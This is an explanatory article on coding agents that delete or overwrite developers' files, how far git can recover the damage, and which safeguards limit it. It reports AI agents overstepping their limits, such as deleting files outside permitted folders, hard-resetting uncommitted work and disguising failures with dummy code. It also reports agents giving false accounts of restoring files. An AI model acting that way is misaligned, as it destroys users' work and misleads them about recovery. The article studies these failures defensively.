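| Easy to recover | 31% | 64 | A file that `git checkout` brings back |
| Recoverable with substantial effort | 29% | 60 | A 2,200-line code file that Codex deleted and the user restored from an offline backup |
| Partly lost | 17% | 35 | A day's uncommitted work, overwritten when Claude Code ran `git checkout` |
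| Totally lost | 23% | 48 | More than 370 gigabytes of personal files that Codex deleted on Windows |

The last two rows add up to the 40% that Zhong and colleagues call unrecoverable. The counts in the third column are upper limits, because the shares exclude reports with no recorded outcome.

The researchers didn't count recoveries made with git separately, but other figures help to show how often git could have helped. In 42% of the reports, the harm reached beyond the project folder, to system files (15%), the user's own files (14%) or secrets (13%). The project's repository would normally have no copy of these. Git could therefore have helped in at most 58% of the reports, and only if someone had saved the right version. Agents overwrote files slightly more often (44%) than they deleted them (39%), and the remaining 17% were leaks.

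At least a dozen of the 290 reports describe an agent discarding a developer's work with git's own commands. Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, ran `git clean` and `git reset --hard` and erased eleven and a half hours of uncommitted work. Codex ran `git restore` on a user's unrelated edits so that a pull request would look clean. While running several sessions on one project, Claude Code hard-reset the main folder to the remote's version and erased two days of uncommitted work on a company's server setup.

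In another case Claude Code ran `rm -rf` in the top folder of a repository instead of the build folder. It deleted `.git` along with more than 76 commits that the developer had never pushed.

### Damage that the developer notices late

The affected users noticed the harm at once in 83% of the reports in which this was known, later in 10%, and never in 8%. Security researchers supplied the reports in the last group, most of which concern stolen passwords and keys.

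Discovering the damage late does little harm if a branch still leads to a commit with the good version. Otherwise, recovery depends on records that are kept for a limited time. By default, git keeps a commit that an agent has reset away for 30 days, and staged contents or a dropped stash for two weeks. Claude Code keeps its session logs for 30 days by default. After six weeks, both git's copy and the log may be gone, although either would have been enough in the first few days.

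Zhong and colleagues don't record how much later these users discovered the damage, so we can't tell how many missed a deadline. Some of the delays are easy to understand. Lovable, a service that builds apps from written requests, got rid of deployment errors by replacing a user's working function with a generic dummy, which made the change look successful. Codex deleted personal photographs on another user's computer over two days, although the user had restricted deletions to the project folder.

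Developers can't rely on the agent to tell them about the damage. In 68% of the reports in which its reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. In 21% it recognised the harm and apologised, and in 11% it gave a false account. In one of these, Codex twice deleted uncommitted files and then claimed to have restored them from git. A developer who believes such a claim will stop looking for the files, even though the time left to recover them is limited.

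### Data loss in 547 GitHub issues

Al Hasan and Biswas gathered 16,586 issues from the GitHub pages of 13 AI coding models and tools. They used votes from three language models to pick out 789 that might describe a safety problem. Three people then read these and removed setup errors, feature requests and ordinary bugs, leaving 547 confirmed failures. On two test sets of 30 and 39 issues, the trained annotators agreed almost perfectly with the lead author.

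One issue could have several labels. Destructive operations, meaning the unauthorised deletion of data, code or system files, appear in 134 of the 547 issues (24.5%). Users reported data loss in 170 (31%), so some lost data in other ways, such as when a faulty tool garbled a file. More than 65% of failures happened while an agent was fixing bugs or setting up and configuring software, tasks that require changes.

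The study rated failures by severity from 1 to 5, which is the closest it came to measuring whether users got their work back. Level 5 ("critical") means immediate, irreversible harm, and level 4 ("high") means severe harm that people can repair with extensive manual work. The researchers put 150 failures at level 5 and 176 at level 4, so on the face of it, 27% of the failures were irreversible and another 32% were serious but repairable.

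The scale combines how bad the harm was with whether anyone could undo it, so the 150 shouldn't be read as a count of permanent losses. One of the two examples of level 5 is the $2,400 Azure bill, where no data was lost. The other is an eight-hour session in which an agent deleted 3,421 lines of working code and added 555 lines that didn't work. The user described 23 days of work as compromised. But exact line counts like these usually come from comparing a project with an earlier saved version. If git produced them, the deleted lines were still in the repository and the user could have restored them quickly.

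The two studies also aren't independent. Both rely heavily on GitHub issues about Claude Code from overlapping periods, so some accidents may be in both.

### How reporting distorts the shares

People rarely write a bug report about a mistake they fixed in ten seconds. If an agent garbles a web shop's `cart.js` and the developer runs `git restore`, there will be no public record of the mistake. Reported cases therefore make damage look less recoverable than it is, and the effect can be large. Suppose agents make 1,000 damaging mistakes, of which developers can repair 900. If developers report one in 30 of the repairable mistakes and one in five of the permanent ones, the public record will contain 30 repairable mistakes and 20 permanent ones. Permanent damage would then make up 40% of reported cases but only 10% of all cases. These numbers are invented, but neither study rules out similar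 ones. Al Hasan and Biswas acknowledge that severe, visible failures are over-represented in issue trackers.

Leaks, which nobody can undo, also raise the unrecoverable share. If Zhong and colleagues labelled every leak unrecoverable, excluding leaks would lower their 40% to roughly 28%. Personal files probably raise the figure too, because many people have no backup of them. Leaving these cases out makes sense when the question is whether git can restore committed code, but they are evidence against the claim that everything an agent does is reversible.

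Some of the work that users reported as lost may also have been recoverable. One user reported that Claude Code had "permanently" deleted three days of stashed work by running `git stash drop`, according to the researchers' summary. Git would normally still have had the stash's commit, and `git fsck` could have found it. Another user said a hard reset had destroyed unpushed commits, among other things, but those commits should have been recoverable through the reflog. People also tend to post soon after an accident and may not report a later recovery. PocketOS's founder, for example, published his account before the data was restored.

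Losses that nobody notices have the opposite effect. A developer who finds a spreadsheet missing may not connect it with an agent's session weeks earlier, so the loss goes unreported. Such losses are mostly permanent, so the reports understate permanent loss. Both collections also include few accidents inside companies. This lowers the total, but it could raise or lower the recoverable share, since companies are more likely to have backups but also have more live systems to damage.

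Together, these distortions probably make 40% much too high an estimate for agents' mistakes in general. The reports also can't show how often mistakes happen, because nobody has counted the sessions that went well. Al Hasan and Biswas acknowledge this limit in their data, which shows the tasks that the reported failures came from but not how likely an agent is to fail at each one.

### Damage in ordinary sessions

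To estimate a rate, researchers need sessions that weren't chosen because something went wrong. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 such sessions from 1,639 repositories, recorded between September 2024 and April 2026. Most came from SpecStory, a tool that saves conversations with coding agents as text files inside the project. The rest came from developers who agreed to publish their logs through a similar tool.

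A language model, GPT-5.4, read each session and picked out episodes in which the developer corrected the agent or objected to something it had done. In a second pass it threw out nearly half of these as poorly supported, leaving 16,118. When two experts checked 200 of them, they accepted 93%. The model also rated how much damage each episode had done:

| Damage | Episodes | Share of episodes |
|---|---|---|
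| None, or only lost effort and trust | About 14,600 | 90.6% |
| Damage that was easy to reverse | 1,361 | 8.4% |
| Damage that was hard to reverse | 11 | 0.07% |
| Impossible to tell from the conversation | About 150 | 0.9% |

This works out at one easily reversed episode for every 15 sessions and one hard-to-reverse episode for every 1,870. A developer who ran ten sessions every working day would have a hard-to-reverse episode about once every nine months. Fewer than 1% of the damaging episodes were hard to reverse, whereas Zhong and colleagues call the damage unrecoverable in 40% of public reports.

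About three quarters of the easily reversed damage was to the code or the task in hand, but this was true of only one of the 11 hard cases. Five of the 11 affected something outside the project, and four affected the state of the project as a whole. In one hard case, an agent rewrote git history and deleted uncommitted work. In another, an agent changed the Terraform files for an app's user pool, the cloud database of user accounts, to let users log in without a password. Applying the changes replaced the pool and destroyed the existing users' data. The developer reverted the code but had to recover the accounts by hand.

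The figure of 11 is probably too low. Tang and colleagues found the SpecStory logs by searching public GitHub repositories, so all of these developers were using git and had pushed their work, including the log. If an agent had wiped a project that existed on only one computer, it would normally have wiped the log too, and the session could not have entered the sample. The method also misses developers who repaired the damage without mentioning it to the agent or discovered it after the session ended.

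The damage ratings are unreliable. On a sample of 100 episodes, the model's rating matched the two experts' agreed answer only 64% of the time, and the experts had initially agreed with each other on 71%. So few episodes were rated hard to reverse that their number would more than double if just one in 1,000 of the roughly 14,600 episodes rated harmless had also been hard to reverse. The researchers repeated the analysis on 500 sessions with a different model, Claude Opus 4.8, and report that hard-to-reverse damage stayed below 2% of episodes. That rules out a rate near 40%, but the true rate could still be almost thirty times the main estimate.

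The sessions were also short. In at least half of the code-editor sessions, the developer sent three messages or fewer. An agent that works alone for hours has more opportunities to do damage, with fewer people watching. Among damaging episodes, 8% of those involving terminal-based agents, which developers tend to give longer tasks, damaged something outside the project, compared with 2% of those involving agents in editors.

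### Rates in staged tests

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents do more than the user asked. It uses 500 harmless-looking tasks, each written so that an agent could do the job properly but could also overstep. In one, the user asks for a quick tidy-up of a folder with five files. Two are rubbish, two belong to the project, and the last, `.env.old`, is the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Three of the four agents tested deleted it. In a real project, git would probably not have had a copy.

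Agents overstepped in 10.8% of runs on average, over about 7,500 runs. The rate ranged from 0.2% to 27.7%, depending on the agent and its model. OpenHands, an open-source agent that asks before continuing, had the lowest rates. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1% of runs in OpenHands and 27.7% in Claude Code.

Many of these actions destroyed nothing. For example, an agent that read a password file without permission counted as overstepping. The table shows results for the three categories most closely related to lost work, from a rerun of the test on some of the models.

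| Type of task | Claude Code | OpenHands | Codex | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning up files | 8.0% | 20.0% | 9.3% | 36.0% |
| Using git | 3.3% | 1.7% | 6.7% | 14.0% |
| Handling data that the agent could destroy | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.7% | 12.8% |
| All 24 types | 12.4% | 2.3% | 8.5% | 12.9% |

Each of the first three rows covers only 25 or 30 different tasks, so the differences between agents are approximate. Clean-up requests still stand out, because even OpenHands, which did well overall, deleted or changed too much in a fifth of them.

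These rates are much higher than a developer should expect in daily work, because every task contained a trap. The researchers kept a task only if a scripted reckless agent set off more traps in it than a cautious one. *SNARE* (2026) reports an even higher rate of 19.5% across 10,000 runs on tasks built to draw out the same behaviour. Qu and colleagues tested the effect of the request's wording on a smaller set of 76 tasks. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 3.9% of runs when the request spelled out what it was allowed to touch, and in 15.8% when that passage was removed.

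The studies recorded whether an agent did something it shouldn't have, but not whether anyone could have undone the damage. Two deletions can count the same in their results even if the developer can reverse one with a single `git restore` and the other destroys the only copy of a password.

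## Why do developers rely on git, and does it make them less careful?

Nearly all the damage that Tang and colleagues found in ordinary sessions was easy to reverse, so a developer who trusts git to undo an agent's mistakes will usually be right. Developers could come to this belief on their own after months of small repairs. They also hear it from other people, and some companies that make coding agents give advice that assumes it.

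### Where developers learn the belief

Willison writes that everything in git can be undone and concludes that there is "minimal risk in trying new things". That is fair for merging, which he is discussing, because merges mostly involve committed code. He adds that developers no longer need to memorise how to do things in git, because agents can do them.

Advice is similar for vibe coding, in which people describe the program they want and let an AI write it, often without reading the code. *Vibe Coding vs. Agentic Coding* (2025), an academic review, recommends frequent commits as "save points" and describes the result as a safety net. *Good Vibrations?* (Pimenova, Fakhoury and colleagues, 2025) draws on 134 Reddit and LinkedIn posts, with more than 5,000 comments, and interviews with 11 practitioners. People recommended version control, among other remedies, for an AI's large and chaotic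 changes. One commenter said version control makes it easy to roll back "when things go off the rails".

Other developers hear the advice after an accident. When Saw_Moe lost a week's work, the first user to reply said to "always use git" with agents and that a week was far too long to go without a backup or a push. The user who called a pushed project safe even from a wiped hard drive had once lost a day's work while using git, and had committed at every build since. Both replies qualify the slogan, since the protection they describe depends on how often someone commits and pushes. Commenters on the 48,000-file case simply told a developer who already had a repository to use git.

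Agent makers differ in how far they encourage the belief. Cline, a coding agent for code editors, stores automatic snapshots, called checkpoints, in a git repository of its own. Cline's documentation page *Checkpoints* tells users that they can let the agent move fast instead of carefully reviewing every change, because "the cost of a mistake drops to nearly zero". It also says checkpoints are the feature that makes automatic approval practical. The claim about cost is nearly true for mistakes confined to the project's files. But Cline's recommended workflow automatically approves commands as well as file edits, and a command can delete a row from the web shop's live customer database.

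Anthropic is more cautious about Claude Code's checkpoints, which it describes as "not a replacement for version control". Checkpoints miss changes made by shell commands and usually those made by subagents. Anthropic tells users to use git to undo the subagents' edits. This is good advice, but it covers only what checkpoints miss. A user could easily assume that git covers the rest, including edits that nobody has staged.

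According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, as of June 2026, Codex checks at launch whether the folder is under version control. If it is, Codex recommends letting the agent edit files and run commands in that folder without asking. Otherwise, it recommends read-only access.

This is a sensible rule of thumb, but the check only confirms that a repository exists. The web shop's folder would pass even with this morning's edits to `prices.js` uncommitted and `shop.db` ignored. OpenAI also advises developers to have no uncommitted changes before they hand over a task, and Codex's default sandbox stops the agent from writing to `.git`.

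### Why cheap undo is a good reason to experiment

Interface designers have long preferred undo to warnings. A List Apart's *Never Use a Warning When you Mean Undo* argues that people form habits, so they will sometimes dismiss a warning without thinking and lose their work. Undo protects them even then. Git handles undo well for committed code, and a developer who can return to the last commit in seconds can let an agent try three designs and keep the best.

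Reading every command also takes time. Suppose the web shop's developer needs ten seconds to read each command, and one command in 100 garbles a committed file that takes two minutes to restore. Repairs then average 1.2 seconds per command, so the developer saves time by not reading. Now suppose one command in 1,000 also destroys the test orders in `shop.db`, which took eight hours to type in. Retyping them would add an average of about 29 seconds per command, so reading would save time if it caught at least a third of the damaging commands.

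These numbers are invented, but they show how the same habit can be reasonable for one file and harmful for the file next to it. The belief is useful to a developer who knows which files it holds for. Waghmare and Sufi conclude that having an undo command is not enough to justify letting an agent act alone. Someone must also have checked that the command works and that the action has no irreversible effects elsewhere.

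### What risk compensation is

Risk compensation means taking more risk because one feels protected. The idea is often traced to the economist Sam Peltzman, who studied the safety standards the United States introduced for cars in 1968, including seat belts. He concluded in 1975 that the standards had brought no overall benefit because drivers responded to the extra safety by driving more intensely. *Give PrEP a chance*, a paper on whether HIV-prevention drugs make people less careful, reports that later research found his results wrong.

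*Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking* (Gamble and Walker, 2016) found this effect in a laboratory experiment. Participants wore an eye tracker mounted on either a bicycle helmet or a baseball cap. The researchers presented the helmet only as part of the eye tracker, and nothing in the tasks could have injured anyone's head, but the helmet group still scored higher on measures of risk taking. If git had a similar effect, developers working in a repository might be more willing to approve a command that affects a live database, which git can't protect.

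Evidence from roads is mixed on whether protection makes people less careful. *Effectiveness of bicycle helmets and injury prevention*, a 2023 review, describes an analysis of crash data whose result barely changed after adjusting for possible risk compensation. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?*, also from 2023, summarises earlier studies of cyclists. One found that helmets had no effect on speed, another that men but not women rode faster with a helmet, and a third that people who always wore one took risks more often. These findings are not enough to assume that git makes developers careless.

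Bhatia and Neuman (2026), in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, apply the idea to the people who build AI agents. If an agent's errors are easy to reverse, they argue, builders may let it act on a less certain guess about what the user wants, because asking more questions annoys people. They present this as a hypothesis and have not measured it in deployed systems. Cline's case for automatic approval follows much the same reasoning, as does Codex's more permissive recommendation for folders under version control.

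Bhatia and Neuman call the problem a moral hazard because the builder of a tool doesn't lose the user's files when the guess is wrong. A developer who trusts git with their own project bears the loss, so they have a stronger reason to be careful.

Undo may also change how people feel about mistakes. The computer scientist Alan Dix told Mercury, a company that publishes articles about technology, that people view their actions differently when they believe they can reverse them. In *Just Undo It* (2024), an experiment in virtual reality, participants used undo whenever they had it. They felt more successful with it, though they didn't necessarily perform better. Some commented that they were "not afraid to make mistakes" and were willing to "take risks". They were describing a setting where undo worked, and their comments alone don't show that anyone took a risk that undo couldn't reverse.

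Some AI agents are also more willing to act when an action is reversible. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested agents on requests for which they had not seen all the relevant records. In one version of the test, 4 of 13 agents went ahead more often, by 21 to 44 percentage points, when the researchers replaced an irreversible action with a reversible one. This isn't evidence about people, but an agent and a developer could make the same mistake. If both wrongly assume that git has a copy of `notes.txt`, the agent might be more likely to delete the file and the developer more likely to approve the command.

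To show risk compensation among developers, researchers would need to find that the same people approve more commands, or read them less closely, because they have git. Risk compensation could also lead developers to commit less often, if they assume without checking that git has saved their work. Comparing git users with non-users would be weak evidence, because the two groups probably differ in experience and in the projects they work on. The extra approvals would be careless only if they involved things git can't restore. For example, approving an edit to `cart.js` unread is reasonable when the current version is committed.

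### What 203 developers reported

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, offer some of the most detailed evidence on how carefully developers check what agents do. In August and September 2026, they surveyed people who were using coding agents, recruited mainly through LinkedIn and the research platform Prolific. They kept 203 of 583 responses after removing incomplete, duplicate and suspiciously fast ones. They asked about seven types of agent action, such as reading secret files, changing live systems and running destructive commands.

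Of the 203 developers, 64% often approved at least one of these types of action without close review. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected services. Wu and colleagues point out that skipping close review can be reasonable when an action is familiar or low-risk.

Developers who reviewed code carefully were not much more careful about approving their agents' actions. Among the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Git protects committed code best, but it can't reverse some of these actions, such as sending data over the internet or changing a live database. Developers who review code carefully can therefore still leave the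 mistakes that are hardest to undo unchecked.

Developers who inspected diffs, which list the lines that changed between two versions of a file, less often approved risky actions without close review. These actions were running destructive or privileged commands, reading secrets, using personal or confidential data, and changing the configuration of live systems. The associations were modest, and careful people may simply be more likely both to inspect diffs and to review actions closely. But git is a common source of diffs, so this result doesn't support the idea that working closely with git makes people careless.

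Developers who gave their agents more freedom did not compensate with closer review or more safeguards. Wu and colleagues compared the freedom developers allowed in 11 kinds of work with how they approved seven types of action. In 48 of the 77 comparisons, developers who allowed more freedom also gave more approvals without close review. The researchers also compared freedom with the use of safeguards, such as restricting what the agent could access, and found no significant association in 110 comparisons.

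Developers who knew about the risks did not review more closely either. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. If knowing about incidents doesn't make people review more closely, teaching them exactly what git can restore may not help.

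Developers in the survey also described what would make them willing to give agents more autonomy. In 34 of 175 usable answers (19%), they asked for ways to reverse mistakes or limit the damage, such as rollback, checkpoints or sandboxes. Far more (66%) wanted agents to be reliable. The 34 were in effect saying that they would take more risk with better protection, which is the closest the survey comes to risk compensation. Their answers also suggest that they did not think git gave them all the protection they wanted.

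In their survey, Wu and colleagues did not ask developers what they thought git could restore, so the 61% is not evidence that git makes people careless. The answers are also self-reported and from a single point in time, so they can't establish cause and effect.

### Other reasons why developers stop reading

According to usage data in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of Claude's permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, but users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, so they can refuse when they look closely. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests altogether.

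Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran even if the tester approved it. Testers refused it only 13.6% of the time. At that rate, ten seconds of reading in the web shop example would save only about four seconds of repair.

The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. A belief about git is unlikely to change that much in one session, so the decline looks more like habit or fatigue. Anthropic published these figures to support replacing manual approval with its automatic check, and the testers worked on a test project instead of their own. Even so, the experiment shows that people can stop reading commands for reasons unrelated to whether they can undo them.

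Experience has a similar effect. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's figures from February 2026. New users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. The rate at which users interrupted the agent also rose with experience, from 5% to 9%. Experienced users may be watching the agent instead of checking each step in advance. Watching works when an agent goes wrong slowly, but not when a script deletes 500 files a second.

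Some developers dislike interruptions. In *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026) surveyed 21 users of coding agents, nearly all with at least eight years of programming experience. Eleven preferred the agent to check in only at key milestones, and two wanted it to check in only when something risky or unexpected happened. For others, the reason is trust in the AI. A commenter in the study by Pimenova and colleagues recommended automatic approval to anyone who trusts the agent, because it makes prototyping very fast.

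Some developers use git as a safety net and still supervise the agent closely. In *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) observed 13 experienced developers and surveyed another 99. Two of the 13 used version control to make rollbacks easier. One of them carefully reviewed every change the agent made. The other, who was working on an unfamiliar task, didn't necessarily read the code but watched the agent's decisions and refused software packages it tried to install. Two cases can't establish a rule, and people may be more careful while researchers are watching.

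### What people misunderstand about git

A developer who is wrong about what git has saved can take too much risk without feeling especially safe. *Git-Assistant* (2026) cites several studies that found misunderstandings and mistakes were common in everyday git use. Some known confusions matter after an agent's mistake.

*An Empirical Investigation of Command-Line Customization* (2020) examined the shortcuts people define for commands they type often. Some users had a shortcut that runs `git add --all` before every commit. Unlike that command, `git commit -a` skips new files, which the paper describes as confusing. Other users had a shortcut that fetches updates from the remote before showing the status, because `git status` doesn't contact the remote on its own. Its "up to date" message may therefore be based on old information.

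*WatChat* (2024), which presents a program that explains surprising results to users, describes similar confusions. In one, a user creates a branch with `git branch my-changes`, deletes a log file and commits the deletion, expecting the main branch to still have the file. But `git branch` creates a branch without switching to it, so the user has deleted the file from the main branch. The earlier commit still contains the file. In another, the user runs `git rm` and thinks the deletion is committed when it is only staged.

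These examples don't show how many developers hold each mistaken idea, or how many expect git to restore an ignored file. The 2020 study cites research in which people generally saw version control as risky, which is hard to reconcile with widespread overconfidence. Agents may be changing this by running the git commands for developers. A developer who leaves the commands to an agent, as Kunze did before the credential files disappeared into a stash, can rely on git every day without ever seeing which files it has saved.

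### An experiment that would settle the question

Nobody appears to have tested whether git changes how developers supervise an agent. Anthropic's method of planting a dangerous request would suit such a test, with three randomly assigned groups:

- The first works in a folder without version control.
- The second works in a git repository, after reading a typical guide which says that git can undo anything.
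- The third works in an identical repository, after reading a list of what git has saved in it and what it hasn't.

Each participant would first do some work of their own in the folder, including committed code, untracked notes and hand-typed database entries. An agent would then start on a task and ask permission for each command. The researchers would replace two of its requests, in random order, with a command to garble a committed file and a command to delete the notes or empty the database. Neither command would run.

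The participants would need something to lose. Busse, Fahl and colleagues (2019) criticise earlier studies of security dialogs because participants faced barely any consequences for ignoring a dialog. Here the researchers could pay a bonus and deduct part of it for any work that an approved command would have permanently destroyed.

| If this is true | Approvals of the command that git could undo | Approvals of the command that git could not undo |
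|---|---|---|
| Git makes no difference | The same in all three groups | The same in all three groups |
| Developers adjust sensibly to git | Higher in both groups with git | The same in all three groups |
| Developers take too much risk because they overestimate git | Higher in both groups with git | Highest in the group that read that git can undo anything |

The second and third groups have the same protection, so any consistent difference between them must come from what they believe about it. The researchers could also count commits in these two groups to see whether people who think git can undo anything commit less often.

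If trust in git halved the share of dangerous commands that people refuse, from 13.6% to 6.8%, a study would need about 310 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the drop. Three groups would require roughly 930 people, fewer than Anthropic hired. The planted requests should come early in the session, because after 50 requests people refuse so few that the rate could not fall much further.

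Companies that make coding agents could get a first answer more easily from their own records, by comparing how the same user approves commands in folders with and without a repository, or just before and just after a commit. Claude Code already has access to the relevant information, because its automatic check looks at git's status before commands that could discard uncommitted work. But developers probably put the projects they care about most in git, and they might read commands more closely there because the work matters. That could hide any tendency of git to make them less careful.

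## Which measures make agent mistakes easier to recover from?

In Anthropic's experiment, people approved most of the dangerous commands they were shown. A developer therefore needs measures that work even when nobody reads the commands closely. Most of the measures below are easy to set up, but none covers everything in the web shop.

### Committing before each run

A commit just before the agent starts closes git's gap for uncommitted work. Zhang Yao, in *Claude Code's Silent Git Reset*, recommends one before every long session and more as the work progresses. In the web shop it takes two commands:

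```
$ git add -A
$ git commit -m "Before agent run"
```

The commit contains this morning's edits to `prices.js`, the staged edits to `checkout.js` and, for the first time, `notes.txt`. If the agent then overwrites these files or runs `git reset --hard`, the developer can restore all three from the commit.

`git add -A` skips `.env` and `shop.db` because git ignores them. It does add any password file that git hasn't been told to ignore, but the developer can catch this by reading `git status` before committing. If the notes are private, the developer can commit them on a branch that never gets pushed. The commit protects only what existed when it was made, so any edits the developer makes while the agent works need their own commits.

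Developers can also make git keep discarded versions for longer. Setting `gc.pruneExpire` and `gc.reflogExpireUnreachable` to `never` stops the automatic clean-up from deleting lost commits and staged contents, but the repository keeps growing. This doesn't help against `git filter-repo`, which runs its own clean-up immediately.

### A remote that the agent cannot rewrite

Pushing the new commit is dependable protection only if the agent can't also rewrite the remote.

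On a server that a team runs itself, an update hook can prevent this. The hook is a script that the server runs just before it moves a branch. According to Git's manual, the script receives the branch's name, old commit and proposed new commit, and can refuse the push unless the new commit descends from the old one. An agent that tried to force the web shop's main branch back by two commits would then get an error. A team can also refuse forced updates and deletions without a script by turning on the server settings `receive.denyNonFastForwards` and `receive.denyDeletes`.

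The equivalent on GitHub is a branch protection rule, which by default blocks force-pushes to the branches it names and prevents anyone from deleting them. The agent can still add a bad commit with an ordinary push, but the earlier commits stay in the branch's history.

An agent that uses the owner's login can remove a protection rule or delete the repository. A separate access token that can push code but not change settings prevents this, as long as the owner's login isn't also stored where the agent can use it.

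Git also has a pre-push hook, which runs on the developer's machine and can stop a push before any commits are sent. It won't reliably stop an agent, which can skip it with `--no-verify` or delete the script.

### Safer resets, and a hook that git never runs

An agent may undo its last commit with `git reset --hard HEAD~1`, which also discards every uncommitted edit to a tracked file. Adam recommends `git reset --keep` instead. In Adam's example, the last commit changed `cloud.svg`, and `rainbow.svg` has uncommitted edits. Both commands undo the commit, but only `--keep` preserves the edits to `rainbow.svg`. If the commit had also changed `rainbow.svg`, `--keep` would have stopped without doing anything, because it aborts when a file it needs to change has local edits, according to Git's manual.

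`--keep` helps only when the agent would discard uncommitted changes as a side effect. Sometimes the agent is trying to discard them, for example to find out whether a test fails without them. `--keep` won't do that, so the agent will probably use `--hard` or `git restore`. The developer can ask for `--keep` in the agent's standing instructions, but the agent may not follow them.

Git never runs the script that Zhang Yao proposes for enforcing the rule and calls "the most direct protection". The script, `.git/hooks/pre-reset`, is meant to refuse a reset while there are uncommitted changes, but git has no `pre-reset` hook, although it does have `pre-commit`, `pre-rebase` and `pre-push`. Git ignores hook scripts whose names it doesn't recognise, without warning, so a developer who installs this one will see nothing wrong until a hard reset goes through. Anyone who has installed it can check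 by editing a file in a spare copy of the project and running `git reset --hard` there.

The closest hook Git has is `reference-transaction`, which runs whenever a command moves a branch and can cancel the move. It can't save uncommitted edits from a hard reset, because the reset overwrites the files before it moves the branch.

### A separate working tree for each agent

Several of the worst losses happened because agents shared a folder with each other or with the developer. Git can attach a second working tree to the same repository, in its own folder and on its own branch:

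```
$ git worktree add ../shop-agent -b agent-discounts
```

The agent works in `shop-agent`, and the developer merges the branch when the work is done. Each working tree has its own files and its own staging area. If the agent runs `git reset --hard` or `git clean` there, this morning's edits to `prices.js` stay untouched in the original folder. The collision that made 876 files look untracked couldn't have happened with separate working trees, because it occurred when ten sessions shared one staging area.

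The new folder starts without `.env` and `shop.db`, because git has no copies to put there. This keeps the originals out of the folder where the agent works, but the shop may not run without them. Giving the agent a test password and a copy of the database is better than linking to the real files, because any change made through a link changes the original.

All the working trees of a repository share one object store, one set of branches and one stash list. An agent in `shop-agent` can therefore run `git stash clear` and empty the developer's stash list, or use `git filter-repo` to rewrite every branch. If it deletes `.git` in the original folder, both working trees lose their history. A full clone in a separate folder has its own `.git` and avoids these problems, but uses more disk space. With either a clone or a working tree, the agent's shell commands can still reach the original folder.

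Developers should also check a working tree for ignored files before removing it. `git worktree remove` fails if there are modified or untracked files, but it deletes ignored ones without warning.

### Checkpoints that the agent tool takes by itself

Everything so far depends on someone remembering to run a command. Checkpoints happen automatically, and they sometimes contain versions that git doesn't.

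Claude Code copies a file before changing it with one of its editing tools, and each prompt from the developer creates a restore point. If the agent overwrites `prices.js` with its Edit tool before anyone has committed this morning's work, git can't restore that work, but the developer can recover it by rewinding to the last prompt. Anthropic describes no exception for ignored files, so an edit to `.env` with the same tool should be reversible too.

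This protection doesn't normally cover shell commands. If the agent runs `rm .env`, or changes a file with the text-editing command `sed -i`, there is usually no copy to restore. According to Anthropic's guide for programmers, the one exception is a file that Claude Code had edited with its own tools in the main conversation, where a rewind also undoes a shell command's changes. The protection doesn't cover `shop.db`, because programs change that file rather than the editing tools.

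Rewinding also skips links to files stored elsewhere. Before version 2.1.216, it followed them, so a rewind could overwrite or delete a file outside the project. Claude Code keeps file snapshots for a session's 100 most recent checkpoints. By default, it deletes them about 30 days after the session last saved one.

Cline's checkpoints record more. After each file edit or command, Cline saves the project's files to its own git repository, called a shadow repository, so a developer can restore a file that the agent deleted with `rm`. According to Cline, the snapshots include "files not tracked by Git", which should cover `notes.txt`. They are less certain to cover `.env` and `shop.db`, because the project's `.gitignore` also applies to a shadow repository unless Cline's developers override it. A developer can check by changing an ignored file in a spare project and trying to restore it.

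*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes OpenDev, an open-source agent that logs file changes so that it can roll them back. OpenDev also has five layers of safety measures, from instructions in the prompt to scripts that users write. These are mainly meant to prevent harmful actions, so recovery depends on the log.

Checkpoints are usually on the same disk as the project. An agent that deletes the home directory may delete them as well.

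### YoloFS, which holds changes until the developer accepts them

YoloFS, a research system by Zhong and colleagues, is a Linux filesystem, the part of the operating system through which programs read and write files. Git and most checkpoints copy particular files at particular moments, but every change an agent's command makes to any file goes through YoloFS, including changes to ignored files, files outside the project and `.git` itself.

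Suppose the web shop's agent runs `git clean -fdx` to fix a broken build.

1. YoloFS records that `notes.txt`, `.env` and `shop.db` are gone but leaves the real files on the disk. To the agent, they appear deleted.
2. When the command finishes, YoloFS takes a snapshot and shows the agent a list of what changed.
3. If the agent realises that this was a mistake, it returns to the previous snapshot and tries something else.
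4. At the end of the session, the developer sees the remaining changes and accepts or rejects them. The agent can't accept its own changes.

Some accesses, such as reading a private key, can't be undone. For these, YoloFS pauses the command and asks the developer about the file involved. A question about one file is easier to answer than one about a long command, and the answer applies to that file whichever program tries to access it next.

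Zhong and colleagues tested Claude Code with and without YoloFS on 11 small projects in which a routine command did hidden damage. For example, a code formatter deleted documentation, and a packaging script deleted the source code. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 projects and asked the user first in the other one. With YoloFS, and no extra instructions to look for damage, it noticed and undid the damage in 8 of the 11.

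In the other three, the agent saw the changes and thought they were intended. In one, an installation script replaced `.env` and a settings file with default values, which the agent considered "safe and expected". The originals were still on the disk, so the developer could have rejected the change, but only if they spotted it in the list. Once the developer accepts the change, the old `.env` is gone. Review still matters with YoloFS, but the developer does it once, at the end, and sees the actual changes.

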